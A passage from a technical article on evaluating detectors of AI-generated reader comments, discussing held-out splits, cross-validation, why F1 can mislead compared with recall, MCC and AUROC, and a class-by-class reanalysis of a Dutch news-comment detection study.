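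Searching for overlapping text is a useful extra check, but the usual settings don't suit comments. Shen and colleagues removed training texts that shared a run of 30 tokens with a test text. Many comments are shorter than that, so a builder would need a much shorter run or a measure of near-duplication.

### Holding out topics, generators and later periods

Splitting by article still leaves other articles about the same event or politician in the training set. A stricter test holds out whole topics. *AI Generated Text Detection* (2026) combined 124,195 texts on 20 topics and at first split them at random. Even logistic regression, a simple classifier, got suspiciously high accuracy by learning the vocabulary of each topic. To fix this, the paper assigned each topic to only one of the training, validation and test sets, with seven topics in the test set.

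Shen and colleagues trained RoBERTa on nine at a time of the ten kinds of text in MAGE, a benchmark that includes Reddit debates and Yelp reviews, and tested it on the kind left out. With the threshold set to flag 1% of human texts, the detector caught an average of 58.8% of the machine-written texts in the kind left out, compared with 80.1% when it had trained on all ten. AUROC fell much less, from 0.982 to 0.934.

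The scores did not show that the detector was often wrong on the unfamiliar kinds of text. There, 99.4% of the scores were below 0.05 or above 0.95, but only 69% of those confident labels were right. The detector gave 60.4% of the human texts a machine score of at least 0.95, so a moderator who trusted high scores would have accused most of the human writers.

A builder can hold out generators in the same way, but leaving out only one version may be a weak test. Go and colleagues also trained a classifier to identify the generator of a comment, and it mistook the May 2024 and August 2024 versions of GPT-4o for each other about 20% of the time. If one version is in the training data, the other isn't really new to the classifier, so holding out the whole family is a better test.

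It also helps to change one factor at a time, so that the cause of any drop in score is clear. *Explaining Generalization of AI-Generated Text Detectors Through Linguistic Analysis* (2026) describes training a detector on one combination of prompt, generator and dataset, then testing it on texts that differ in only one of the three. *DETECTRL-X* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) separated domains from generators in this way, using texts in eight languages. A fine-tuned mDeBERTa, a multilingual encoder, had a macro-F1 of 99.96% on familiar material, 99.33% on unseen generators and 96.04% on unseen domains. The last score still looks excellent, but its shortfall from 100% is about a hundred times larger than on familiar material.

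The split can also change how detectors rank. In *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails*, tree-based models were the most accurate on the corpus they were trained on, but linear models performed more consistently on other data.

Time-based splits are harder to arrange because human writing and generators both change. *Hitting a Moving Target* (2026) tested detection methods on human-written abstracts from 2010 to 2020, before ChatGPT existed. One method estimated that 2.3% of sentences from 2010 and 15.1% of sentences from 2020 were AI-generated. The true figure was zero in both years, so the false alarms came from changes in how people write.

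A builder can run a similar test on comments by training on human comments from, say, 2018 and 2019 and testing on those from early 2022. Both periods predate ChatGPT, and the difference in false alarm rate between them shows how fast the detector goes out of date. This seems easier than finding recent comments known to be human-written.

The effect of a generator's age is easy to confuse with the effect of how common it was in the training data. One detector in *LLMTrace* (2025) had a higher F1 on newer generators, by about 0.11 per year of release date, probably because the oldest generators in the test were small open models that were rare in its training data. A fair time split puts only generators released before a chosen date in the training set and later ones in the test set.

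Text published after a detector's release is hard to label reliably. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (2026) includes a test on 1,000 US news articles published on 10 and 11 November 2026, after the release of every detector involved. Nobody knew for certain whether people or AI had written the articles, so the labels came from Pangram, a commercial detector. The test therefore measures agreement with Pangram, including any mistakes it makes.

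### Cross-validation and random seeds

One held-out group of articles may be easy or hard by chance. Cross-validation reduces this risk by dividing the data into, for example, five parts and training five detectors, each tested on the part left out of its training, so that every comment is used for testing once. The builder should look at the five scores as well as their average, because a detector that scores 95% on four parts and 70% on the fifth has a weakness that the 90% average hides.

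Cross-validation doesn't fix leakage if the comments are divided at random, because comments from the same batch end up in different parts and all five scores are too high. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* points out that random cross-validation can't even reveal this problem, since it breaks up the groups that would expose it. The parts need to consist of whole articles, topics or generators. Tseng and colleagues made each part a single article, testing on the Dutch comments from one article at a time and training on the rest.

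Training also involves chance. A number called the random seed determines the starting weights of the classification layer and the order of the training comments, so two runs with different seeds produce different detectors from the same data. Shen and colleagues trained with three seeds on FAID, a benchmark of academic texts labelled human, machine or mixed. The standard deviation of accuracy was 0.1 points on familiar material, 0.8 on an unseen domain and 1.5 on unseen generators. Runs that score almost the same on familiar material can therefore differ noticeably on a harder test, where the comparison matters more. Three seeds give only a rough estimate of this spread, which can't be estimated at all from a single run. The builder should report the mean and spread over all seeds, because reporting only the best run is another way of choosing by test score.

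### Detector types compared on Korean comments

Go and colleagues ran more than twenty detectors on their Korean comments. The table shows one or two of each type. The F1 scores are for the machine-written class.

| Detector | F1 | Human recall | Machine recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MFD, the best of 12 statistical methods | 77.2% | 82.7% | 73.2% |
| GPTZero | 41.7% | 60.9% | 53.5% |
| English ChatGPT detector, off the shelf | 67.8% | 0.0% | 99.9% |
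| GPT-4o, no examples | 37.5% | 98.6% | 23.4% |
| GPT-4o, 100 examples in the prompt | 66.7% | 96.9% | 51.5% |
| GPT-4o, fine-tuned | 98.2% | 97.7% | 98.7% |
| KcBERT, fine-tuned | 95.3% | 98.8% | 92.1% |
| XDAC (KcBERT with added features) | 98.5% | 97.4% | 99.3% |

Only the last three would be of much use to a moderator, and F1 is a poor guide to the rest. The English ChatGPT detector labelled almost every comment as machine-written, yet it scored a higher F1 than GPT-4o with 100 examples, which caught half of the machine comments and wrongly flagged only 3% of the human ones. GPTZero did badly whichever of its figures are right, but they are inconsistent. On an even mix of human and machine comments, its two recalls would give an F1 of about 56%, which doesn't match the reported F1.

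XDAC scored highest, 0.3 points above the fine-tuned GPT-4o. With 10,000 test comments, sampling error alone is about ±0.25 points for each detector, and each has only one reported result, so the two are effectively tied. GPT-4o reached its score with 400,000 training comments, compared with XDAC's 2 million, and without special tokens for line breaks or repeated characters.

XDAC and the fine-tuned GPT-4o differ far more clearly in speed. XDAC classified 428 comments per second on local hardware, while the fine-tuned GPT-4o classified 0.2 per second at $0.00023 per comment. The team later took 5.24 million comments from a live news site. At these rates, classifying that many would take XDAC about 3.4 hours and the fine-tuned GPT-4o about 303 days. The GPT-4o run would cost about $1,200, so time is the bigger obstacle. Sending more requests in parallel would probably help, since the ordinary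 GPT-4o handled 10 to 14 comments per second.

Only the fine-tuned detectors had trained on comments from these generators and prompts, so the comparison doesn't show that fine-tuned encoders are better in general. The others were tested on short Korean comments without that training. Shen and colleagues criticise the literature for often comparing new detectors with an old classifier that nobody has fine-tuned on the same data. When they did fine-tune a plain RoBERTa, it matched or beat most of the specialised detectors. The fairest test of XDAC's design in the Korean table is therefore the comparison with plain KcBERT, which XDAC beats by 3.2 points.

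Two other benchmarks help show how much of the gap comes from familiarity. In Wu and colleagues' tests, the statistical method Binoculars scored about 76% on both familiar and unseen domains. The fine-tuned encoders lost four or five points on unseen domains but were still far ahead. Li and colleagues found almost no gap when they trained on only 1,600 texts. RoBERTa had an accuracy of 93.5% and Binoculars 92.0%, but the test set of 200 texts was too small to separate them. RoBERTa was three times as fast, at 7 milliseconds per text. Fine-tuning seems to help most when the builder has plenty of labelled comments that resemble the live ones.

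### Large language models as detectors

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and prompted models have since become much better at this task. *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 general-purpose models by asking them, without examples, whether a person or a machine had written a text. The same models had generated the machine texts.

| Release of the detecting models | Mean F1 | False alarm rate | Miss rate on texts by 2026 models |
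| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 to early 2024 | 22.8% | 13.0% | 81.9% |
| 2024 to 2025 | 52.5% | 36.5% | 48.1% |
| 2026 | 93.1% | 3.6% | 13.4% |

The best prompted model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, averaged 99.2%, matching a fine-tuned encoder on familiar data. This result supersedes the March 2026 conclusion of Baidya and colleagues that prompting lags far behind fine-tuning, which they based on tests of only GPT-4o-mini and open models of up to 14 billion parameters. Adding examples to the prompt made Llama-3.1-8B worse in their experiments, but it helped GPT-4o on the Korean comments.

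Yuan and colleagues took their human texts from a public benchmark, so the newest models may have seen them in training. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* provides some evidence against memorisation as the main explanation. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol did about as well on 200 stories published or generated after their training data ended as on the other fiction in the study.

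Length is a more serious limit. Yuan and colleagues typically requested 150 to 300 words in their prompts, more than ten times the length of the average Korean comment. Bhushan and colleagues tested detectors on short answers from trainee tutors. A fine-tuned GPT-4o was 80% accurate, a simple classifier with 13 style features was 77% accurate, and GPTZero was 70% accurate. Even these figures are uncertain, because two people labelled the answers by judgement, using the same rubric that supplied the 13 features.

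Go and colleagues have published their test comments, so anyone can run a current model on them and report recall for each class. The model should also be tested on newly generated comments, in case its training data included the published ones.

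## What F1 measures and what it leaves out

F1 reduces the four outcomes of a test to one number, so detectors that fail in opposite ways can get the same score. The way F1 is calculated also makes scores from different test sets hard to compare.

### From four outcomes to one number

Let TP (true positives) be the machine comments that the detector catches, FN the misses, FP the false alarms, and TN the human comments it correctly leaves alone. Machine precision is TP / (TP + FP) and machine recall is TP / (TP + FN). The harmonic mean is 2 divided by the sum of the two inverses:

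F1 = 2 / [(TP + FP)/TP + (TP + FN)/TP] = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

F1 doesn't count true negatives, which here are the human comments a detector correctly leaves unflagged. Suppose a detector catches 900 of 1,000 machine comments and wrongly flags 50 human ones. Its F1 is 0.923 whether those 50 came from 1,000 human comments or from 100,000, although the false alarm rate is 5% in the first case and 0.05% in the second.

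This omission made sense in the fields that F1 comes from. *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score* (Chicco and Jurman, 2020) traces the formula to two ecologists, Dice and Sørensen, who introduced it independently in the 1940s. Van Rijsbergen reached it again for document search and explained it in *Evaluation*, a chapter of a 1979 textbook. He compared the set of relevant documents with the set that the search returned, counted the documents that were in only one of them, and divided by the sum of the two sets' sizes. F1 is one minus the result. Nobody gives a search engine credit for the millions of irrelevant documents it didn't return. In a comment section, however, the equivalent group is the people whose comments the detector correctly left alone.

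FP and FN have equal weight in the formula, but on a fixed test set a miss lowers F1 slightly more than a false alarm does, because it also reduces TP by one. The ratio of the two effects is (2 − F1) / F1, so at an F1 of 0.90 one miss lowers the score as much as 1.22 false alarms, and at 0.99 the two are practically equal. Few moderators would deliberately choose to weight the two errors this way.

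Van Rijsbergen did provide a way to change it. His general measure has a parameter β for a user who cares β times as much about recall as about precision. In counts, it is

Fβ = (1 + β²)TP / [(1 + β²)TP + β²FN + FP]

With β = 0.5, a false alarm has four times the weight of a miss in the denominator. F1 uses β = 1, and researchers usually adopt it without discussing whether it suits their problem.

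### Opposite errors behind the same score

On a test set of 1,000 machine and 1,000 human comments, two very different detectors can both have an F1 of 0.90 for the machine class. One could have a recall of 0.9 / 1.1 = 81.8% and no false alarms, while the other could catch every machine comment but wrongly flag 2 / 0.9 − 2 = 22.2% of the human ones.

| Detector | Missed | False alarms | Machine F1 | Human F1 | Macro-F1 |
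| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cautious | 182 | 0 | 0.900 | 0.917 | 0.908 |
| Even | 100 | 100 | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| Eager | 0 | 222 | 0.900 | 0.875 | 0.888 |

The cautious detector flags no human comments but misses nearly one machine comment in five, while the eager detector catches every machine comment but also flags more than one human comment in five. Their macro-F1 scores are 0.908 and 0.888, so a reader who saw only those scores would probably conclude that the detectors were about equally good. Their F0.5 scores differ more, at 0.957 and 0.849.

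Real detectors with nearly the same F1 can also make very different errors. Li and colleagues reported accuracy and F1 for 26 detectors on 100 human and 100 machine texts, which is enough to calculate how many texts of each kind a detector classified correctly. If a detector made *e* errors in total, the number of machine texts it caught is TP = F1 × *e* / (2 × (1 − F1)). MPU, a fine-tuned detector, had an F1 of 91.3%, and LASTDE++, a statistical method, had 91.1%. By this calculation, MPU caught all 100 machine texts but wrongly flagged 19 human ones, while LASTDE++ missed 13 machine texts and wrongly flagged 4 human ones.

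The fine-tuned RoBERTa in the same test had a higher F1 than Binoculars, 93.9% against 91.8%. All 13 of RoBERTa's errors were false alarms, whereas Binoculars had 5 false alarms and 11 misses. These counts are rough because the test had only 100 texts per class, but someone choosing a detector for moderation would want to know them.

### The score for flagging everything

A program that labels every comment as machine-written has perfect recall. If half the comments in the test set are machine-written, its precision is 50%, so its F1 is 2 × 0.5 × 1 / (0.5 + 1) = 0.667. This is the natural baseline for F1 on a balanced test set, though a reader used to accuracy might expect 0.5.

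More generally, if a program flags a random share *q* of comments and a share *p* of the comments are machine-written, its expected F1 is 2*pq* / (*p* + *q*). A coin flip therefore gets 0.5 on an even mix. Expected F1 rises with *q*, so a program with no information scores best by flagging every comment. Tuning the threshold of a weak detector to maximise F1 may therefore push it towards doing the same.

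In Go and colleagues' Korean test, an off-the-shelf ChatGPT detector flagged practically every human comment and still had an F1 of 67.8%. That is about one point above the baseline, and roughly what flagging every comment would score if 51% of them were machine-written. Among Li and colleagues' detectors, NPR flagged all 200 texts and scored 66.7%. The SimpleAI detector scored only 27.9%, even though its labels contained at least some information, since it caught 17 machine texts and flagged 5 human ones.

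### How the score changes with the machine share

The F1 formula can also use rates instead of counts. Let *p* be the machine share of the test set, *r* the machine recall and *f* the false alarm rate. As shares of all comments, TP is *pr*, FN is *p*(1 − *r*) and FP is (1 − *p*)*f*, which gives

F1 = 2*pr* / (*pr* + *p* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

The same detector therefore gets a different F1 on every mix. Here are the scores for one with *r* = 90% and *f* = 5%:

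| Machine share | Machine F1 | Macro-F1 | Machine F1 for flagging everything |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 87.5% | 0.944 | 0.830 | 0.933 |
| 50% | 0.923 | 0.925 | 0.667 |
| 10% | 0.766 | 0.867 | 0.182 |
| 1% | 0.263 | 0.618 | 0.020 |

The first row has the mix of MultiSocial, the social-media benchmark by Macko and colleagues, whose test set has seven machine texts for every human one. On that mix, a detector that labels every text as machine-written gets a machine F1 of 0.93. Macko and colleagues avoided this problem by reporting AUROC, and macro-F1 with the threshold set for a 5% false alarm rate on the training data. Their best detector, a fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, had a macro-F1 of 0.870. If its false alarm rate was also 5% on the test data, its machine recall was about 93%, and its macro-F1 on an even mix would be 0.94. A reader who compared 0.870 with a score from a balanced benchmark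 would underrate the detector.

Even F1 scores from one paper may not be comparable, because the share of machine-written comments can differ between groups. Go and colleagues broke their scores down by comment length. The ChatGPT detector scored 34.8% on comments of fewer than 6 words, 78.2% on those of 6 to 12 words and 70.7% on longer ones. It flagged practically everything, so its F1 depended almost entirely on the machine-written share, and the scores fit shares of about 21%, 64% and 55%. The share affects good detectors' scores too. XDAC fell from 98.5% overall to 94.1% on the shortest comments. With its overall error rates and a machine-written share of 21%, it would have scored about 95.0% there, so most of the drop could come from the lower share.

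The share of comments that are machine-written can also change which detector has the higher F1. XDAC outscored the plain fine-tuned KcBERT by catching more machine comments, but it also raised more false alarms. If both keep their error rates from that test, KcBERT scores higher once the machine share falls below about 14%. At a share of 2%, XDAC's F1 would be 0.61 and KcBERT's 0.73. Raising XDAC's threshold might restore its lead, but the published scores don't show whether it would.

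Piérard, Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck (2025), in *What Is the Optimal Ranking Score Between Precision and Recall?*, explain such reversals geometrically. Their result means that on a fixed test set F1 ranks detectors by

*r* / (*f* + *p*/(1 − *p*))

When machine comments are rare, the last term is close to zero and F1 ranks classifiers roughly by *r*/*f*, which gives the same order as precision. When machine comments dominate, the term is so large that *f* hardly matters, and F1 ranks classifiers roughly by recall. F1 is a compromise between precision and recall, and the balance depends on the share of machine comments that the test set's creators included.

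F1 depends on the share of machine-written comments in the test set. One remedy is to recalculate the score for an even mix of human and machine comments, as 2*r* / (*r* + *f* + 1), which requires both the recall *r* and the false positive rate *f*. The problem is an old one, and Van Rijsbergen wrote in *Evaluation* that comparisons between document collections had to account for the share of relevant documents in each.

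### Different scores called F1

There are several ways to calculate a single F1 for two classes. Suppose the detector with 90% recall and a 5% false alarm rate runs on 1,000 machine-written and 9,000 human comments. It catches 900 of the machine-written comments and wrongly flags 450 of the human ones.

| Score | Value |
| --- | --- |
| F1 for the human class | 0.969 |
| Weighted F1 | 0.949 |
| Micro-F1 | 0.945 |
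| Macro-F1, from averaged precision and recall | 0.874 |
| Macro-F1, average of the two F1 scores | 0.867 |
| F1 for the machine class (binary F1) | 0.766 |

Binary F1 covers one class, normally the positive one. Weighted F1 averages the two classes' scores, weighted by class size, so here the human class gets 90% of the weight. Micro-F1 pools the counts of both classes before applying the formula. Every error is then a false positive for one class and a false negative for the other, so the result equals accuracy. Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, found no clear reason to prefer weighted F1 to accuracy, and showed that an additional error can raise weighted F1.

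Papers use the name macro-F1 for two different calculations. One, the meaning used here, calculates F1 for each class and averages the results. The other averages precision and recall separately across the classes, then takes the harmonic mean of the two averages. The overview *Metrics for Multi-Class Classification* (2020) uses the second definition.

Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, proved that the harmonic mean of average precision and average recall is never lower than the average of the per-class F1 scores, and can be up to 0.5 higher. They also showed that the two methods can rank the same classifiers differently. One of their examples can be adapted to a detector that is given 100 machine and 10,100 human comments, and flags all the machine comments and 10,000 of the human ones. Machine recall is 1 and machine precision is about 0.01, while human precision is 1 and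 human recall is about 0.01. Both F1 scores are therefore 0.02, and so is their average. But average precision and average recall are both 0.505, and so is their harmonic mean. Opitz and Burst recommend averaging the per-class F1 scores because this doesn't give a high score to a classifier with such unbalanced precision and recall in each class.

The label "micro" is also ambiguous. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025), a paper about using language models as judges, uses "micro average F1" as another name for binary F1 in two-class problems. Chicco and Jurman use "micro" for the score based on averaged precision and recall. Readers need a formula to know which score is meant, but Opitz checked 42 overview papers from a series of language-processing competitions and found one in only 23.8% of them. Nearly three quarters gave no reason for their choice of metric, or only a stock phrase such as "as is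 standard".

The same ambiguity arises in cross-validation, where the builder has a precision and a recall for each fold. Opitz and Burst's proof uses only pairs of precision and recall, so it also holds when the pairs come from folds instead of classes. Imagine two folds, each with 100 machine and 100 human comments:

- In the first, the detector catches 70 machine comments and flags 1 human one, for an F1 of 0.819.
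- In the second, it catches 99 and flags 39, for an F1 of 0.832.

The mean F1 is 0.825. Average precision is 0.852 and average recall is 0.845, and the F1 calculated from those averages is 0.848, which is higher than the detector scored in either fold. This happens because high precision in one fold offsets low precision in the other when they are averaged first. The two figures are equal only if the ratio of precision to recall is the same in every fold. Calculating F1 from the combined counts of both folds gives 0.826, which is close to the mean here, but this method gives larger folds more influence.

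Van Rijsbergen advised reporting an average over search queries together with the distribution it came from. The same advice applies to averages over folds, whichever method a builder uses.

### What the alternatives show and hide

The simplest replacement for F1 is to report machine recall and human recall side by side. Neither changes with the share of machine-written comments, provided that the comments within each class stay similar. Opitz recommends reporting recall for each class when there are few classes, partly because readers can use the recalls to estimate precision for a different class mix. However, it isn't always clear from two numbers which classifier is better. Both recalls also depend on the threshold, and each is still an average over topics, generators and writers.

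Balanced accuracy is the average of the recall on machine comments and the recall on human comments, (*r* + 1 − *f*) / 2. It is a rescaled version of Youden's J, *r* − *f*, the gap used earlier to measure how far human and machine comments differ. *Balanced Accuracy* favours this metric for choosing a judge whose labels will be used to estimate how common something is. A detector that flags everything gets 0.5, whatever the mix of human and machine comments. On the Korean comments, the ChatGPT detector gets 0.50 and GPT-4o with 100 examples in its prompt gets 0.74, although their F1 scores are within about a point of each other.

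Like F1, balanced accuracy doesn't show which kind of error a detector makes. The cautious and eager detectors from the first table score 0.909 and 0.889. Balanced accuracy also gives one percentage point of misses the same weight as one point of false alarms. On a site where 99% of comments are human, a point of false alarms affects 99 times as many comments as a point of misses.

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is the correlation between the true labels and the detector's labels, and it uses all four cells:

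MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for guessing. Chicco and Jurman argue that all scientific fields should prefer it to F1 for two-class problems. In one of their examples, a classifier labels 90 of 91 sick patients correctly but gets all 9 healthy people wrong. Its F1 is 0.95 and its MCC is −0.03. In another, with 50 people in each group, the classifier labels 47 sick patients but only 5 healthy people correctly. Its F1 is 0.66 and its MCC is 0.07. Their 2023 paper, *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) should replace the ROC AUC*, extends the argument to AUROC.

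These examples are a good reason not to rely on F1 alone, but MCC has some of the same faults. It changes with the share of comments that are machine-written. The detector with 90% recall and 5% false alarms has an MCC of 0.85 on an even mix, 0.75 when 10% of comments are machine-written and 0.36 when 1% are. Swapping the numbers of misses and false alarms leaves MCC unchanged only on an even mix, and even there the cautious and eager detectors have similar scores, 0.832 and 0.798. Opitz adds that an extra error can sometimes raise MCC, and that MCC's denominator makes it harder to interpret.

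AUROC needs no threshold because it measures only how well the detector ranks machine texts above human ones. Some of Li and colleagues' results show what AUROC adds and what it leaves out. As before, the counts of misses and false alarms come from the reported accuracy and F1.

| Detector | F1 | Missed, of 100 | False alarms, of 100 | AUROC | Machine recall at 1% false alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
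| MPU | 91.3% | 0 | 19 | 0.999 | 98% |
| LASTDE++ | 91.1% | 13 | 4 | 0.962 | 84% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 90.3% | 12 | 7 | 0.956 | 85% |
| GLTR | 90.2% | 8 | 12 | 0.940 | 20% |
| TOCSIN | 70.5% | 2 | 80 | 0.950 | 79% |
| NPR | 66.7% | 0 | 100 | 0.800 | 3% |

MPU's 19 false alarms came from a badly placed threshold. With a stricter one, it could have caught 98 of the 100 machine texts while flagging at most one human text. F1 depends on the threshold as well as the detector, and MPU's AUROC shows that the detector itself was excellent. But someone who chose TOCSIN for its AUROC of 0.950 and used its supplied threshold would flag four out of five human writers.

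AUROC also averages over false alarm rates that no moderator would accept. GLTR is 0.016 behind Fast-DetectGPT on AUROC, but at a false alarm rate of 1% it catches 20% of machine texts, while Fast-DetectGPT catches 85%. In Macko and colleagues' results, DetectLLM-LRR, another statistical method, was slightly ahead of Fast-DetectGPT on AUROC (0.746 to 0.742) but well behind on macro-F1 at the 5% setting (0.252 to 0.361).

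The last column of the table, machine recall at a fixed false alarm rate, comes closest to what a moderator needs to know. However, it covers only one false alarm rate, and measuring it takes many human texts. Li and colleagues also reported recall at a false alarm rate of 0.1%, which 100 human texts can't measure, since a single false alarm is already 1%. In practice that column shows recall with no false alarms in the sample. Even a detector with no false alarms on 100 human texts could wrongly flag about 3% of human texts in general. The figure also depends on the threshold producing the same false alarm rate on new comments, which it often doesn't.

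Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, object to judging a classifier at one fixed threshold. They recommend measures such as the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the detector's score and the true label (1 or 0), and offer a version limited to a plausible range of thresholds. Such a measure suits a builder who doesn't yet know how strict the site will be, but it is still one average over both classes, so it can't show whom the errors affect.

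### When F1 is a reasonable choice

F1 can serve as the single number a builder needs to choose among twenty checkpoints if all of them run on the same validation set, that set has the mix of human-written and machine-written comments expected in use, and a miss and a false alarm do about equal harm. F1 depends on the share of machine-written comments, but this doesn't matter here because the share is the same for every checkpoint. If the harms are known and unequal, it is more direct to multiply the number of each kind of error by its harm and add the results.

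F1 is also better than accuracy when machine comments are rare. If 1% of comments are machine-written, a program that never flags anything is 99% accurate, but its F1 for the machine class is 0. Chicco and Jurman give a milder example, in which a classifier finds only 2 of 11 positive cases and has an accuracy of 0.90 but an F1 of 0.29.

Piérard and colleagues offer a theoretical defence of Fβ scores, showing that all of them, unlike the plain average of precision and recall, satisfy a set of axioms for sensible rankings. If one detector is better on both precision and recall, Fβ always ranks it higher. But when precision and recall rank detectors differently, there is no special reason to treat F1 (β = 1) as the fair compromise. On a medical-imaging leaderboard with 16 entries, they found that the ranking halfway between those by precision and by recall came from β = 0.426.

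## A Dutch news-comment study read class by class and article by article

The 2023 study by Tseng and colleagues is still worth reading closely, although it is old for this field and its generator, GPT-3.5, is long out of date. It reports recall for each class, prompt and news article, so readers can see the separate results behind the average. *Comparing human opinions to GPT-3.5 generated opinions on Dutch news articles* (Tseng, 2023), the bachelor thesis behind the paper, also prints the confusion matrix for each of the 60 detectors. Checking the published averages against these matrices shows that a few are wrong.

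### How the experiment worked

Tseng and colleagues took ten articles from the Dutch news site NU.nl on subjects where opinions differ. Each article had at least 100 reader comments. They kept only top-level comments, since replies tend to drift off topic.

They then had GPT-3.5 invent two commenters, or personas. Persona 1 is a middle-aged accountant with two children who plays tennis. Persona 2 is a 32-year-old marketing manager who likes travel, running and yoga. GPT-3.5 wrote comments as each persona from three kinds of prompt:

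- Zero-shot (ZS): the article's title.
- Few-shot (FS): the title and the four human comments with the most likes.
- Context (CL): the title and the article's introduction.

Every prompt asked for "varied and critical" opinions about as long as the average human comment under the article. Three prompts and two personas make six settings. FS-2, for example, is the few-shot prompt with persona 2. The team aimed for 100 comments per setting and article, or 6,000 in all, but GPT-3.5 couldn't produce 100 in one reply, so they asked for 25 at a time (20 for few-shot). Some replies broke off early, which left 5,855 comments. The team generated extra comments where needed to balance the classes.

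For each setting, the researchers fine-tuned ten RobBERT detectors, each on comments from nine articles, and tested each detector on the article left out. The topic was therefore new to the detector, but the machine-written comments came from the same generator, prompt and persona as those in its training data. This test is harder than a random split but much easier than detecting comments from an unknown campaign.

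The label 1 means "human" in this study, so what the paper calls a "false positive" is a miss here.

### Six settings with almost the same F1

The first three columns of figures are the published averages. The last two come from averaging the ten matrices for each setting.

| Setting | F1 | Machine recall | Human recall | Machine recall, matrices | Human recall, matrices |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
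| ZS-1 | 0.912 | 0.924 | 0.912 | 0.924 | 0.920 |
| FS-1 | 0.936 | 0.914 | 0.940 | 0.932 | 0.940 |
| CL-1 | 0.925 | 0.922 | 0.928 | 0.922 | 0.928 |
| ZS-2 | 0.923 | 0.918 | 0.936 | 0.908 | 0.936 |
| FS-2 | 0.934 | 0.896 | 0.962 | 0.906 | 0.962 |
| CL-2 | 0.920 | 0.966 | 0.873 | 0.966 | 0.873 |

F1 runs only from 0.912 to 0.936, which looks like six versions of the same result. But FS-2 has the second-highest F1 and the lowest machine recall. ZS-1 has the lowest F1 and, in the published column, the second-highest machine recall. Someone who picked the "best-detected" setting by F1 would have picked one of the settings where more machine comments got through. (The F1 here matches macro-F1, so a high human recall can make up for a low machine recall.)

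The matrices weaken this reading without overturning it. FS-2 still has the lowest machine recall, but by 0.002. ZS-1 drops to third place on machine recall, and its F1 comes out at about 0.92, level with ZS-2 and CL-2. (One of the 60 matrices, for CL-2 on article 10, is a copy of another. The figures above use the values that the published averages imply for it.)

CL-2 is an outlier. Its detectors caught 96.6% of the machine comments, more than in any other setting, and wrongly flagged 12.7% of the human ones. The human comments were nearly the same in all six settings, since half of the articles had no more than 110 to choose from. The difference therefore came from training on comments written with the CL-2 prompt, which made the detectors more likely to call any comment machine-written.

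The machine precision of 0.888 for CL-2 means that 11 of every 100 comments labelled machine-written came from people. Tseng took it to mean that 11 of every 100 generated comments passed as human, and so named CL-2 the setting hardest to tell from human opinions. In fact, only about 3 of every 100 generated comments in this setting passed as human.

### Ten articles with very different errors

The table by article averages over the six settings. The rows are in order of the miss rate.

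| Article | Date | F1 | Miss rate | False alarm rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Covid curfew as a "serious option" | Jan 2021 | 0.892 | 18.8% | 2.5% |
| 5. Supermarket withdraws World Cup advert | Nov 2022 | 0.913 | 13.0% | 4.3% |
| 6. Compensation for students without grants | Mar 2022 | 0.937 | 10.7% | 2.0% |
| 3. EU advice on Covid travel certificates | Nov 2021 | 0.931 | 8.7% | 5.2% |
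| 10. Misconduct at *The Voice* | Aug 2022 | 0.948 | 6.2% | 4.2% |
| 8. Prime minister's apology for slavery | Dec 2022 | 0.927 | 4.8% | 9.7% |
| 2. Russian athletes at the Paris Games | Feb 2023 | 0.928 | 4.2% | 10.2% |
| 4. Football captain refuses rainbow armband | Oct 2022 | 0.945 | 3.5% | 7.5% |
| 9. Limits on international students | Feb 2023 | 0.914 | 2.0% | 15.2% |
| 7. Russia invades Ukraine | Feb 2022 | 0.926 | 1.8% | 12.8% |

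Detectors missed nearly one in five machine-written comments under the curfew article, where the F1 score was 0.892, but fewer than one in fifty under the invasion article, where it was 0.926. Under Article 9, the F1 score was 0.914, but detectors wrongly flagged more than one in seven human commenters.

Articles with higher miss rates tend to have lower false alarm rates. The five articles with the highest miss rates have false alarm rates of 2.0% to 5.2%, while the other five have rates of 7.5% to 15.2%. Across the ten articles, the correlation between machine recall and human recall is about −0.8. Tseng noticed a similar trade-off between precision and recall on six of the articles.

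The cause may be that scores shift while the cut-off stays fixed, as Baidya and colleagues saw on unfamiliar data, but nobody has tested that here. Misses and false alarms were unbalanced on almost every article, but they were nearly equal in total. Counting 100 comments of each kind per matrix, the 60 detectors made 442 misses and 441 false alarms, about 7.4% in each direction. Someone who saw only those totals would not notice the imbalance on individual articles.

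The matrices also show extremes that both sets of averages hide. In setting CL-1, about a third of the machine comments on article 1 passed as human, and in ZS-1, 30% of those on article 5 did. The CL-2 detector for article 9 flagged 20% of the human commenters.

### Which differences are larger than chance

Each matrix rests on about 100 machine and 100 human comments. If a detector's true recall is *p* and the *n* test comments are independent, the usual rough 95% margin is

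margin = 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

With *p* = 0.90 and *n* = 100, this is ±5.9 points, and at a recall of 0.67 it is ±9.2. A difference of a few points between two single matrices therefore means very little.

ZS-1's average machine recall has a margin of about ±6 points. Treating the roughly 1,000 machine comments behind each setting's average as independent would give ZS-1 a margin of only ±1.6, which is far too narrow because recall depends so much on the article. If chance alone made the articles differ, ZS-1's recall would vary between them with a standard deviation of about 2.7 points. The reported standard deviation is 8.4, and for CL-1 it is 10.3. Each setting's average is therefore only as reliable as a sample of ten articles, and for ZS-1 the 1,000 comments carry roughly as much information as 100 independent ones.

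(The "±" figures in the published table by article are smaller than they should be. For recall they match the average absolute deviation of the six settings. The ordinary standard deviation of article 1's machine recall is 9.9 points, where the table has 8.5.)

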